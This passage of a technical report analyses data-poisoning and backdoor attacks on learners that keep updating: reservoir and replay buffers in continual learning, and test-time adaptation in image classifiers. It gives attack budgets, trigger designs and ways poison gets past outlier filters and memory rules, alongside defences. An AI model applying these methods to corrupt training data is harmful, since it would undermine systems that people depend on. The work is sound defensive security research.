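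The reservoir's advantage over a window grows as it processes more requests, even though its storage stays fixed. After 100,000 genuine requests, moving the reservoir's average by one radius takes about 172,000 attack requests. It takes 1,000 under average-out with n = 1,000, and 693 under oldest-out. All three learners train on the equivalent of 1,000 requests, so fixed storage alone doesn't make the attack easy. The sliding window is easy to attack because each new request gets a weight of 1/1,000, however much traffic came before.

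When genuine traffic continues during the attack, the reservoir has the same cap as the other rules, ν/(1 − ν). It approaches this cap as slowly as a learner that keeps everything, and recovers as slowly afterwards.

### When the attacker sends his points

The k/T chance given at the start of this section also implies that an attacker gains little from timing. Suppose he injects 500 points into a stream of 100,000, and the learner stores 1,000. The table, also calculated for this report, gives the expected number of his points in the final working set.

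| When the 500 points arrive | Reservoir | Random-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the very start | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly | 5 | about 5 | 5 |
| In one burst, ending 2,000 arrivals before the end | 5 | 53 | 0 |
| In one burst at the very end | 5 | 394 | 500 |

A final burst fills half of the oldest-out window but only about 0.5% of the reservoir. To fill half of the reservoir, the attacker would then have to send another 100,000 points. If he fixes his timing in advance, the number of his points in the reservoir after the burst is between 1 and 10 in about 98% of cases. If he instead times each point by watching the reservoir, the expected number is still five, because the martingale argument applies to the set of injected points.

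These figures are for the end of the stream. A reservoir, like a face template, is easiest to poison when it is new, because a burst of the attacker's items makes up a larger share of a short stream. If the attacker sends the first 500 of 1,000 items, half of the reservoir is poisoned at that point, and the share falls to 5% only once 10,000 items have arrived.

Five points out of 1,000 would hardly affect an average, but they could matter to a more fragile model, such as the lists of permitted characters in *WAPP*. After 100,000 arrivals, an attacker needs about 100 attempts to get one point into the reservoir. If he can see the reservoir, he can stop as soon as the point gets in. The point then has an even chance of still being there after another 100,000 arrivals, whereas under oldest-out it would be gone after 1,000.

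Genuine changes in traffic enter the reservoir just as slowly. If a website replaces all its pages after 100,000 requests, an oldest-out window of 1,000 consists half of new traffic after 500 requests, or about 50 minutes at the rate Kloft and Laskov recorded. The reservoir needs another 100,000 requests to reach the same share, which takes about a week. If the change comes after a million requests, it needs another million, or about ten weeks. A reservoir therefore limits how much data the web filter stores, but does not keep that data current when traffic changes.

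A defender can choose a point between these extremes by setting a floor on the admission probability. With a floor of 1% and a reservoir of 1,000, each request after the probability reaches the floor moves the average by (x − c)/100,000 in expectation. The learner then behaves like average-out with n = 100,000, although it stores only a hundredth as many requests. An attacker who supplies all the traffic needs 100,000 requests to move the average by one radius. After a sudden change in genuine traffic, the new traffic needs about 69,000 requests, or nearly five days at the same rate, to fill half of the reservoir.

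## Replay buffers in continual learning

A neural network that learns several tasks one after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce its error on the current data. If those data include nothing from an earlier task, the changes can ruin performance on that task without raising the training error. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and work on continual learning tries to prevent it.

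In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort internet traffic records into normal traffic and seven kinds of attack. The network classified 99.97% of the test records correctly after learning all eight classes together, but only 0.52% after learning them in four stages of two classes each. That 0.52% is exactly the last two classes' share of the test set.

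A replay buffer is a small store of past examples that the network keeps training on while it learns new ones. In the same experiment, storing 1% of each class's training records raised the final accuracy to 99.49%, and storing 10% raised it to 99.94%. Forgetting is also milder when old classes keep arriving. When every stage included normal traffic, the network without a buffer reached 77% accuracy, but 77% of the records were normal traffic, so it had still forgotten most of the attacks.

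Some continual learners store no past examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. They minimise

error on the new task + λ × Σ I_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

where θ_i* is the old value of parameter i, I_i is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Generative replay instead trains a second network to produce imitations of earlier data, which the main network rehearses in place of real examples. Most of the published attacks below target these methods, so they provide only indirect evidence about buffers.

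### What each way of filling the buffer lets through

A continual learner needs a rule for which examples to store, and each common rule favours a different kind of poison.

| Rule | What the buffer keeps | Poison most likely to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Ring buffer | the latest examples of each class | the last examples sent under a given label |
| Reservoir | a uniform random sample of the stream | no particular kind |
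| Class-balanced | an equal number of random examples per class | examples labelled as a rare class |
| Herding | examples whose average is close to the class average | examples that look typical of their label |
| Selection by loss | examples that the network gets wrong | mislabelled examples |
| Selection by diversity | examples unlike those already stored | unusual examples |

A ring buffer uses oldest-out, usually with a separate window for each class. Oldest-out guaranteed that poison would be removed from the web filter, but in a ring buffer poison may stay indefinitely, because a class's window stops moving when its task ends. If the buffer holds 50 pictures of cats and no more arrive, those 50 remain for the rest of training. An attacker who can still submit pictures labelled "cat" needs only 50 to replace every genuine one.

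Class balancing keeps rare classes in the buffer, but it also makes their examples, including poisoned ones, much more likely to be stored. Suppose a stream of 100,000 examples has ten classes, one of which has only 50 genuine examples, and the attacker adds 50 more under the same label. A class-balanced buffer of 1,000 has room for 100 examples per class, so it stores all 50 poisoned examples. A plain reservoir of the same size would store an average of 0.5 poisoned examples. If the attacker chose a class with 10,000 genuine examples, the class-balanced buffer would also store about 0.5 on average.

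Herding, the selection rule used by the iCaRL method, picks examples one at a time so that their average stays as close as possible to the class average μ, measured in the network's own features. This tends to exclude obvious outliers, but if an attacker could place several examples exactly at μ, herding would choose all of them before any genuine example. Hitting μ exactly would require detailed knowledge of the network. Mislabelled images may also look typical by the time herding runs, if the network has already learned to associate them with the wrong label.

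### How often the network rehearses a stored example

If each training step uses b examples drawn at random from a buffer of k, then an example that stays in the buffer for S steps has an expected number of rehearsals of

S × b/k

Suppose a network learns five tasks of 10,000 examples each, making ten passes over each task. After the first task, every step combines 64 new examples with 64 from a buffer of 1,000. Each task takes about 1,560 steps, so the network rehearses each stored example about 100 times per later task. If an example from the first task stays in the buffer to the end, the network trains on it about 410 times, including the ten original passes. In one-shot training with ten passes over all 50,000 examples, the network trains on each example ten times.

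Few examples stay that long in a reservoir, where the chance of being stored falls as k/T. If the learner updates the reservoir after each task, an example from the first task has a 10% chance of being there during the second task and a 2.5% chance during the fifth. The network rehearses each first-task example about 21 times on average, whether genuine or poisoned, so a reservoir does not increase the poison's expected share of the rehearsed data from that task. It still carries the poison into later tasks and makes the result depend more on luck, since most injected examples are never rehearsed and a few are rehearsed hundreds of times.

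The attacker gains much more if the rule for filling the buffer favours his examples. Suppose 50 poisoned examples from the first task enter the buffer under a rare label and stay to the end. They make up 0.1% of the 50,000 examples in one-shot training. With replay, they account for about 20,500 of the 900,000 times the network trains on an example, or 2.3%.

The effect of the replacement rule is easier to see when the network trains on each new example only once and combines equal numbers of new and stored examples in every step. Oldest-out and random-out store every arrival, so the network rehearses each one once on average before it leaves. A reservoir stores fewer examples and keeps them longer. At position s in the stream, an earlier example has a k/s chance of being in the reservoir, and each new arrival brings a stored example an average of 1/k rehearsals. The buffer size cancels,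 and adding up 1/s from position t to position T gives an average of about

ln(T/t)

An example at position 10,000 in a stream of 100,000 is rehearsed 2.3 times on average. With a buffer of 1,000, nine out of ten such examples never enter the buffer, and the rest are rehearsed 23 times on average.

Some systems do not fix b. Ariffin and colleagues combine the whole buffer with the new data and draw batches of 256 from the mixture, with up to 100 passes per stage. A stored record gets as many passes per stage as a new one, but the buffer's share of each batch depends on how much new data there is. With a 1% buffer, stored records make up about 4% of the training data in the second stage and 66% in the last, because the last stage adds only 3,545 new records and the buffer holds about 6,800. A poisoned buffer therefore has the most influence when the new task is small.

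### Different kinds of access

An injection attacker relies on the learner's rule to store his examples, whereas an attacker with write access to the buffer can change stored examples directly. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) found in *Amnesia* that an attacker who controls only which stored examples the learner rehearses can also increase forgetting. Some attacks described as data poisoning also require more access than injection does.

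### Planting false memories

In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) injected data to plant a backdoor, a hidden association between a small mark (the trigger) and a label chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a frame around each image, too faint for a person to see. On black-and-white digits, the frame raised the brightness of the border pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

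The network learned five tasks in turn. The attacker added marked images with a false label only during the last task, where they amounted to 1% of the training data. The attack targeted the first task, which the network had learned from clean data. The table shows the network's accuracy on first-task images with and without the attack.

| Data | Learner | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
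| Rotated digits | EWC | 88% | 10% |
| Rotated digits | SI | 88% | 14% |
| Rotated digits | Generative replay | 95% | 11% |
| House numbers | Generative replay | 63% | 14% |
| Photographs | Generative replay | 81% | 40% |

The researchers added the trigger to the test images of every class except the one whose label the attacker wanted, so even a perfect attack leaves some correct answers. Each photograph task had only two classes, and the network gave the false label to 99% of the photographs with the trigger. The paper describes this as forgetting, but these figures measure the network's response to the trigger, not whether it had lost the first task on ordinary images. Accuracy on the other four tasks, tested without the trigger, hardly changed.

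Earlier versions of the attack needed more poison or a more visible mark. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) used a visible pattern against elastic weight consolidation (EWC). *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) added marked images to every task except the first, at a ratio of 1%.

None of the learners in the 2022 experiments had a buffer of real examples, so there was no replacement rule to test. The poison also arrived in the last task, so it was never rehearsed. Generative replay gives the current task a weight of 1/T after T tasks, so in the fifth task the poisoned images carried only about 0.2% of the total weight. This was enough because the rehearsed images had no frame, so training on them did not correct the false association. Rehearsing clean examples from a buffer would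 not correct it either.

### Making the network forget ordinary images

Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, tried to make a network less accurate on first-task images that contain no trigger. Their simpler attack adds first-task images with wrong labels to the data for the fourth and fifth tasks. An operator might notice these images because they belong to the wrong task. The PACOL attack therefore uses correctly labelled images from the current task. It calculates how the mislabelled images would change the network's parameters, then slightly alters the pixels of the correctly labelled images until training on them would cause a similar change.

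The table gives first-task accuracy under generative replay. The PACOL figures are for an attacker who knows the network's parameters.

| Data | No poison | 1% mislabelled | 1% PACOL | 5% PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93% | 50% | 87% | 83% |
| Digits in pairs | 87% | 23% | 72% | 66% |
| House numbers | 71% | 36% | 69% | 60% |

On photographs, 1% of either kind of poison reduced accuracy only from 78% to 77%. An attacker who designed PACOL images on a substitute network with a different structure often did about as well as one with full knowledge. With 5% poison on the paired digits, the attacker with the substitute network reduced accuracy to 64%.

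Mislabelled images do so much damage here partly because the real first-task images are gone. The first pair of digits has roughly 12,000 training images, and 1% of the last two tasks' data is about 240 images. In one-shot training, the correct images would outnumber the mislabelled ones by about fifty to one. In generative replay, the mislabelled images are the only real first-task images in the later training data, because the correctly labelled ones are all generated. The generator also learns from the fourth task's poisoned data, so it may reproduce some of the poison during the fifth.

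A buffer of real first-task images would restore some of the correct examples, but Liu and Ditzler did not test one. They tested EWC and SI, neither of which stores examples. On rotated digits, first-task accuracy under EWC fell only from 63% to 61% with 1% mislabelled images, but to 33% with 5%.

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) also attacked EWC and SI through the data for a new task. They point out that a learner without access to earlier data can't track its performance on earlier tasks. An operator with a buffer of correctly labelled examples could at least test for this kind of forgetting. The same test would miss a backdoor, because the stored examples don't contain the trigger.

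BrainWash, a 2024 attack by Abbasi and colleagues, makes small changes to the current task's data so that the model forgets earlier tasks. According to Sharshar and colleagues, it particularly harms EWC, which has no replay buffer, so this attack doesn't depend on one either.

### Backdoors that survive later learning

Continual learning can also remove a backdoor. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three well-known backdoors during the first of five tasks. The learner used learning without forgetting, a method that stores no past examples. All three backdoors stopped working after two or three further tasks, as the network's attention shifted from the trigger to the object in the picture.

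Replay could prevent this fading if some of the marked examples entered the buffer, because the network would keep training on them. Early poison would then be more useful to the attacker than it is against a learner that forgets.

Guo and colleagues made their backdoors last in a different way. One version of their attack changes the code that calculates the network's error, and another requires control over training on a single task. Both require more access than injecting data does. The version that controls one task concentrates the backdoor in parameters that matter for that task, because these tend to change little during later training. In one measurement, such parameters changed by 0.05 on average over the following tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones.

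They tested this version on six continual-learning methods, two network designs and three image collections, using a small black square as the trigger in 5% of the first task's images. The attack's success rate was above 90% in most cases and never below 82%. Only one of the six methods, A-GEM, stores real past examples, so the results can't be used to compare replacement rules. With the simpler network design, the average success rate was almost the same for methods that rehearse real or imitation examples (90.7%) as for those that don't (90.6%).

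### Blocking what the network learns next

All these attacks target tasks the network has already learned. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) study attacks they call learning blockers, which make a current or future task harder to learn. For example, the attacker labels pictures of the digit 2 as 9s before the network has seen any real 9s. When the real ones arrive, the network already associates that label with the shape of a 2.

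Researchers ran 4,480 tests of six poisoning attacks on three continual-learning methods. iCaRL has a fixed-size buffer filled by herding, ER-ACE also rehearses stored examples, and DER adds a new group of features for each task and freezes the old ones. Labelling all of one task's images with a later task's label lowered iCaRL's accuracy on the later task by up to 62 percentage points on digits. On photographs, the same attack lowered DER's accuracy by up to 40 points.

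The buffer is one possible explanation for iCaRL's losses. It stores the mislabelled 2s as examples of 9, so the network rehearses them while learning the real 9s. The results for DER suggest that this isn't the only cause, since its frozen features could also preserve the wrong association.

The subtler attacks, which altered pixels slightly and left the labels unchanged, blocked future tasks less consistently. Altering one task's images to block the next sometimes helped the network instead. In one version, iCaRL's accuracy on the next task rose in five of eight cases. Altering the target task's own images was much more effective, reducing accuracy on that task to near zero.

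These attackers also had more power than an injection attacker. The label attack rewrote an entire task, and the pixel attacks altered an average of more than 2,000 of the 5,000 photographs in each task. Kluss and Bunzel leave attacks on small subsets to future work, so it is unclear whether someone who could add only 1% of the data could block a future task.

### Changing the stored labels

Ariffin and colleagues tested an attack by someone with write access to the buffer. After each learning stage, the attacker replaced the label of every stored record with a random wrong one. The network then trained on these records again in every later stage. The researchers repeated the attack with buffers that kept 1%, 5% and 10% of each class's training records.

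| Buffer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.95% |
| 1% of each class, every label wrong | 0.53% |
| 5% of each class, every label wrong | 0.52% |
| 10% of each class, every label wrong | 0.52% |
| No buffer | 0.52% |

The percentages are buffer sizes, and at every size the attacker changed all the labels in the buffer. Size probably made so little difference because even the smallest buffer held thousands of records, all mislabeled. The experiment doesn't show how many labels an attacker would have to change, or whether an injection attacker could do comparable damage.

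Judging by the paper's own figures, the poisoned network probably learned the last two classes well and mislabelled nearly all earlier traffic, although the paper concludes that it could no longer learn even the current stage. The last two classes make up 0.52% of the test set, so a network that recognised only those would score almost exactly what the poisoned network did. The macro-F1 score, which weights all classes equally, was also much higher with the poisoned buffer (0.21) than with no buffer (0.001).

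Because an operator would notice such a collapse at once, the same study tested a quieter attack, which altered timing measurements in some stored records and labelled them as normal traffic. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, while most estimates of the success rate on marked attack traffic were between 95% and 100%. Three of the nine estimates were impossible values above 100%, which the researchers attribute to their method of comparing the errors of two separately trained networks. The attack clearly had a strong effect, but the exact rates are uncertain.

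### Filtering what enters

A filter can examine new data before the network trains on or stores them. Liu and Ditzler tested four general outlier filters on tasks in which 1% of the training data was poisoned. Each filter could remove 5% of the data. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples the filters removed using features from a network trained on the first task.

| Filter | Mislabelled digits | PACOL digits | Mislabelled photographs | PACOL photographs |
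|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | 96% | 8% | 58% | 5% |
| One-class SVM | 66% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 82% | 7% | 59% | 3% |
| Local outlier factor | 30% | 8% | 17% | 3% |

The one-class SVM learns a boundary around normal data, as in the face systems described earlier. An isolation forest flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor flags points in unusually sparse regions.

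Removing 5% of the data at random would also remove about 5% of the poison. Most of the filters therefore did little or no better than chance against PACOL, whose images keep their correct labels and stay close to ordinary ones. The SVM did clearly better than chance on photographs. Liu and Ditzler measured how much poison the filters removed, but not how well the network performed after training on the filtered data.

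PACOL's changes are kept small to get past outlier filters in general, but they aren't tailored to any particular filter. An attacker who knew that the system used an SVM could also look for images inside the SVM's boundary. Filters could still help the defender, because they may force the attacker to stop using mislabelled images, which did much more damage than PACOL at the same dose. However, at least four-fifths of what a filter removes under these conditions is genuine data.

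A filter could also check only the examples about to enter the buffer. This would require fewer checks, since a reservoir admits only a small part of a long stream, perhaps few enough for a slower check or even for a person to inspect. However, the network normally trains on new examples before or while it stores them. A clean buffer would limit later rehearsal of poison but wouldn't stop Umer and Polikar's attack, in which the poison caused its damage during the last task.

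Protecting the buffer against later changes is a separate problem. Ariffin and colleagues recommend integrity checks, searches for abnormal contents and periodic checks of stored labels, but did not test these measures. An integrity check could detect labels changed in storage, but not an injected example, because the learner itself stored that example in its poisoned form. Label checks can't be used on memories that don't store labels.

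None of these studies tests several replacement rules under the same attack while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Kluss and Bunzel attacked both iCaRL and ER-ACE, but those methods also differ in how they train and classify. Ariffin and colleagues compared proportional and class-balanced buffers, but only without an attack. At a 1% budget, with normal traffic confined to the first stage, final accuracy was 99.67% with the proportional buffer and 99.49% with the class-balanced one. As described, both buffers would hold nearly the same contents, since keeping a fixed percentage of every class preserves the original proportions. Although the two performed similarly on clean data, a buffer with equal room for each class could store a hundred times as much poison under a rare label as a plain reservoir.

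## Models that adapt to recent unlabelled inputs after deployment

Most deployed image classifiers don't learn from the pictures they classify, so one user's picture can't change another user's answer. But their accuracy falls when the pictures stop resembling the training data, for example when a car drives into fog. Test-time adaptation lets a deployed classifier adjust itself to the inputs it receives. Nobody labels these inputs, so the classifier learns from its own predictions, much as a face recognition system does when it updates its own template.

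Adaptation can raise accuracy substantially. *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports results on CIFAR10-C, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with artificial noise, blur or bad weather. An unadapted network classified 57.7% of them correctly, and TENT, a common adaptation method, raised this to 81.0%.

### How one input affects the prediction on another

Many of these methods work through batch normalisation, a step that image networks repeat at many layers. It rescales each feature z, one of the numbers the network computes from a picture:

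output = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. A conventional network keeps the μ and σ from its training data. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recalculates them from the current batch of inputs, which brings features shifted by fog back into the range that later layers were trained on.

Suppose a batch contains four pictures with feature values of 2, 4, 4 and 6, and yours is the 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 your output is +1.41. If the first picture instead comes from an attacker and has a value of 20, the mean becomes 8.5, the standard deviation 6.69 and your output −0.37. The later layers now receive a negative number for the same picture. Each batch acts as a tiny working set, which the system replaces completely when the next batch arrives.

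TENT also adjusts γ and β, using a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the network gives one class all the probability. Other methods treat the most likely class as the correct label. These adjustments carry over to later batches, so a poisoned input can also affect people whose pictures arrive afterwards.

### Malicious images in the same batch

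*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the shared batch. The attacker knows the network's current parameters and can read everyone else's inputs. They adjust the pixels of their own images until the network gives a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered image.

The researchers tested six adaptation methods with batches of 200. On ImageNet-C, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, attacks with ten malicious images succeeded in 93–99% of trials, depending on the method. On CIFAR10-C, attacks with ten succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and attacks with forty succeeded in 83–93%. The attacker could also try to raise the overall error rate on other people's images. With 20 malicious images per batch, that rate rose from 48% to 79% on ImageNet-C when the network adapted only μ and σ.

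The malicious images in these tests could look strange. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8 brightness levels out of 255, making them almost invisible, the attacker needed 32 malicious images per batch to reach a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C.

### Three rules for a memory of 64 inputs

Consecutive inputs often resemble one another. A car's camera on a motorway records mostly other cars, and a network that adapts to those pictures alone may become worse at recognising pedestrians. Three methods therefore keep a memory of 64 inputs, balanced by predicted class, and adapt to those. They also replace the current batch's μ and σ with running averages, so an attacker's input must enter the memory before it can affect other people through adaptation.

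Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, combine class balancing with reservoir sampling:

1. Predict the new input's class and add one to n, the number of inputs seen in that class.
2. If the memory has room, store the input.
3. If the memory is full and other classes have more stored inputs than this one, replace a random input from the largest class or classes.
4. If this class is itself among the largest, store the new input with probability m/n, where m is the number of stored inputs in the class. It replaces a random one of them.

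NOTE doesn't check how confident the prediction is, so an attacker only needs an input that the network assigns to one of the smaller classes in memory. With ten classes, a smaller class always exists because 64 isn't divisible by ten. When the memory is balanced, four classes hold seven inputs and the other six hold six, and any input assigned to one of those six is certain to enter. If the attacker sends one input for each class, with no other inputs arriving in between, at least six of the ten enter the memory, however long the stream has been running. A plain reservoir of 64 would admit fewer than 1% of inputs after 10,000 arrivals, so NOTE's rule loses much of a reservoir's protection against late bursts.

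RoTTA, the method that Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, propose, prefers recent and confident inputs. It gives each one a score, where lower is better:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−A/64)) + U/ln C

A is the number of inputs that have arrived since this one, U is the entropy of the model's prediction for it, and C is the number of classes. The age term runs from 0.5 to 1 and the uncertainty term from 0 to 1.

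1. Predict the new input's class and calculate its score with A = 0.
2. If its class has less than an equal share of the memory and there is room, store it.
3. If its class is below that share but the memory is full, find the stored input with the highest score in the largest class or classes. If its class already has its share, look within that class instead.
4. Replace the input found in step 3 if the new one has a lower score. Otherwise discard the new one.

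Here the attacker needs an input that the network classifies with near certainty. A new input with no uncertainty scores 0.5, lower than everything already stored, so it is always added, and it tends to stay. For example, if genuine inputs have an uncertainty term of 0.3, they score 0.8 on arrival and cannot replace the poisoned input until about 89 more inputs have arrived.

SoTTA has a stricter acceptance test but a simpler way of choosing what to discard:

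1. Predict the new input's class and take the probability of that class as the confidence.
2. Discard the input unless its confidence exceeds a threshold, which was 0.99 for CIFAR10-C, 0.66 for CIFAR100-C (a version with 100 classes) and 0.33 for ImageNet-C.
3. If the memory has room, store the input.
4. If the memory is full, replace a random input from the largest class, or from the new input's own class if that is the largest.

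Every input that passes the threshold enters, so this is random-out with class balancing. The threshold excludes many pictures of unfamiliar objects or random noise. It is less effective against an attacker who can craft images that the network confidently misclassifies.

Later methods change these rules again. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) describes a memory that discards the oldest input in the new input's predicted class, so it has the same weakness as a ring buffer. According to *BP-TTA* (2026), RoTTA lags behind when conditions change often because it adapts only to stored inputs. BP-TTA instead adapts to the incoming batch, leaving out surplus inputs from common classes and adding stored ones from rare classes. This should help it follow genuine change, but it also lets an attacker's latest inputs directly affect the next update.

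### Attackers with less access

An outsider would rarely have the access that Wu's attacker has. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assume that the attacker sees neither the network's parameters nor its outputs. The attacker knows what kind of data the network was trained on, so he trains a substitute network on similar data and uses it to design poisoned images.

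The attacks targeted four adaptation methods, including test-time training (TTT), which rotates each picture and adapts the network to predict the rotation. Ten poisoned images reduced TTT's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. A poisoning ratio of 0.1 caused a drop of only 6.13 percentage points. Four defences, including training on attacked images and reducing the number of colour levels, did not stop the attacks.

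Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both studies may overstate the danger, because Wu's attacker sees other people's inputs and Cong's sends all his poisoned inputs before the network starts adapting to genuine ones. Su and Li's attacker knows only the network's original weights, which may be public, and the network's answers to his own inputs. He uses those answers to keep a copy of the network up to date, and uses the copy to design his poisoned inputs.

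The attacker still has considerable power because he supplies half of all inputs and can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is about ten times the almost invisible one in Wu's tests. Su and colleagues introduced two new attacks. One creates images that leave the network uncertain between wrong classes, and the other creates images that it confidently misclassifies. The table shows error rates on other people's CIFAR10-C images for these attacks and for earlier ones, which were adapted to the same restrictions. Without adaptation, the network's error rate was 43.8%.

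| Method | No attack | Wu's attack | Cong's attack | Uncertain images | Confident images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

EATA gives less weight to uncertain inputs or ignores them, and the confident images did it more harm. RoTTA and SoTTA may have the same weakness, because their memories also favour confident inputs. CoTTA changes its predictions slowly by averaging the network's weights over time, and ROID keeps mixing in the original weights.

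CoTTA and ROID were less well protected on ImageNet-C. When the attacker concentrated the poison in short periods, the most damaging attack raised CoTTA's error rate from 63% to 72% and ROID's from 50% to 60%. But every adapted network in the ImageNet-C tests made fewer errors than the unadapted one, which had an error rate of 82%.

### Whether the memory helped

Memory helps when nobody is attacking. Yuan and colleagues tested RoTTA on CIFAR100-C while the kind of image damage kept changing, and its average error rate was 35.0% with its memory rule and 46.3% without it. A memory doesn't guarantee stability, though, since NOTE also has one and its error rate reached 98% by the end of the same test.

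None of the methods in Cong's experiments or Su's main comparison keeps a memory of past inputs. Gong and colleagues did test RoTTA and SoTTA, but not NOTE, against Wu's attack, with one malicious image for every genuine one. The table shows accuracy on the genuine images.

| Method | Memory | CIFAR10-C, no attack | CIFAR10-C, attack | CIFAR100-C, no attack | CIFAR100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
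| Batch μ and σ only | no | 78.4% | 55.9% | 53.7% | 29.2% |
| TENT | no | 81.0% | 68.9% | 59.5% | 31.9% |
| RoTTA | yes | 75.5% | 78.4% | 48.7% | 51.5% |
| SoTTA | yes | 82.2% | 84.5% | 60.5% | 61.9% |

Both methods with a memory became more accurate under attack. A likely reason is that Wu's attack works through the current batch's μ and σ, which these methods don't use directly. The malicious images were only slightly altered, so they may also have served as useful extra data. Images designed to enter the memory and do damage from there would be a much harder test.

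SoTTA's second protection steers the network towards weights where a small change would not make its predictions much less certain. With this protection but without the memory rule, accuracy under attack on CIFAR10-C was 83.4%, and adding the rule raised it only to 84.5%. The memory rule without the protection gave 40.9%, well below the unadapted network. The rule made a much larger difference when the unwanted inputs were random noise, raising accuracy from 60.5% to 80.0%. It therefore seems good at keeping out junk, but there is little evidence that it keeps out carefully designed poison.

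Class balancing may also do little against newer attacks. If an attacker pushes many inputs towards one label, the model tends to give similar genuine inputs that label too, and the label becomes suspiciously common. The attack in Nguyen (2026), *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, makes the network misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger. The overall mix of predictions looks normal, so a memory that balances classes would have no unusual imbalance to correct. Nguyen reports that the attack is robust against existing defences. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends test-time poisoning to federated systems, where clients personalise a model for their own data.

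### Resetting the network or keeping part of it fixed

The most direct way to stop damage from accumulating is to restore the original weights before every input. Cong and colleagues note that the version of TTT that does this performs much worse than the version that carries its changes forward. Resetting between batches reduces performance less, but it can't protect users whose inputs share a batch with the attacker's. The method that adapts only μ and σ already starts afresh with each batch, and Wu's attack still succeeded against it in 99.5% of ImageNet-C trials with ten malicious images.

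At every update, CoTTA gives each weight a 1% chance of being reset to its original value. These random resets limit drift as mixing 1% of archived data into every training set does. If poison pushed a weight the same distance at each update, the weight's expected displacement would level off at 99 times that distance. When Su and colleagues tested random resets as the only defence on CIFAR10-C, the error rate fell from 73.9% to 50.7% under the uncertain images and from 54.1% to 29.7% under the confident ones. A combination of three other defences reduced both error rates to about 20%: ignoring uncertain inputs, training on altered copies of each image, and averaging the weights over time. Adding random resets to these three gave no further improvement.

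Keeping most of the network fixed isn't enough if the attacker can still influence the rest. The parameters that NOTE updates by gradient descent are only about 0.02% of the trainable parameters in ResNet18, but they affect the processing of every picture. Wu and colleagues therefore limited how far the normalisation could move, by mixing the batch's statistics with those from training:

μ = τ × μ_training + (1 − τ) × μ_batch

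They mixed the variances in the same way. In the four-picture example, suppose the training mean was 4 and the training variance was 2. With τ = 0.6, your output under attack would be +0.05 instead of −0.37. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ rose above 0.6. At that setting, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded in about 20% of trials against a network trained on attacked images to resist them. Using only the training statistics in the last 16 normalisation layers gave further protection but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. An attacker with more malicious images could still often succeed.

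With τ = 1 and no weight updates, the classifier is back to one-shot training, and no user can affect another's result. But it also loses the gains from adapting. In SoTTA's tests without an attack, accuracy would fall from 82.2% to 57.7% on CIFAR10-C and from 39.8% to 14.6% on ImageNet-C.
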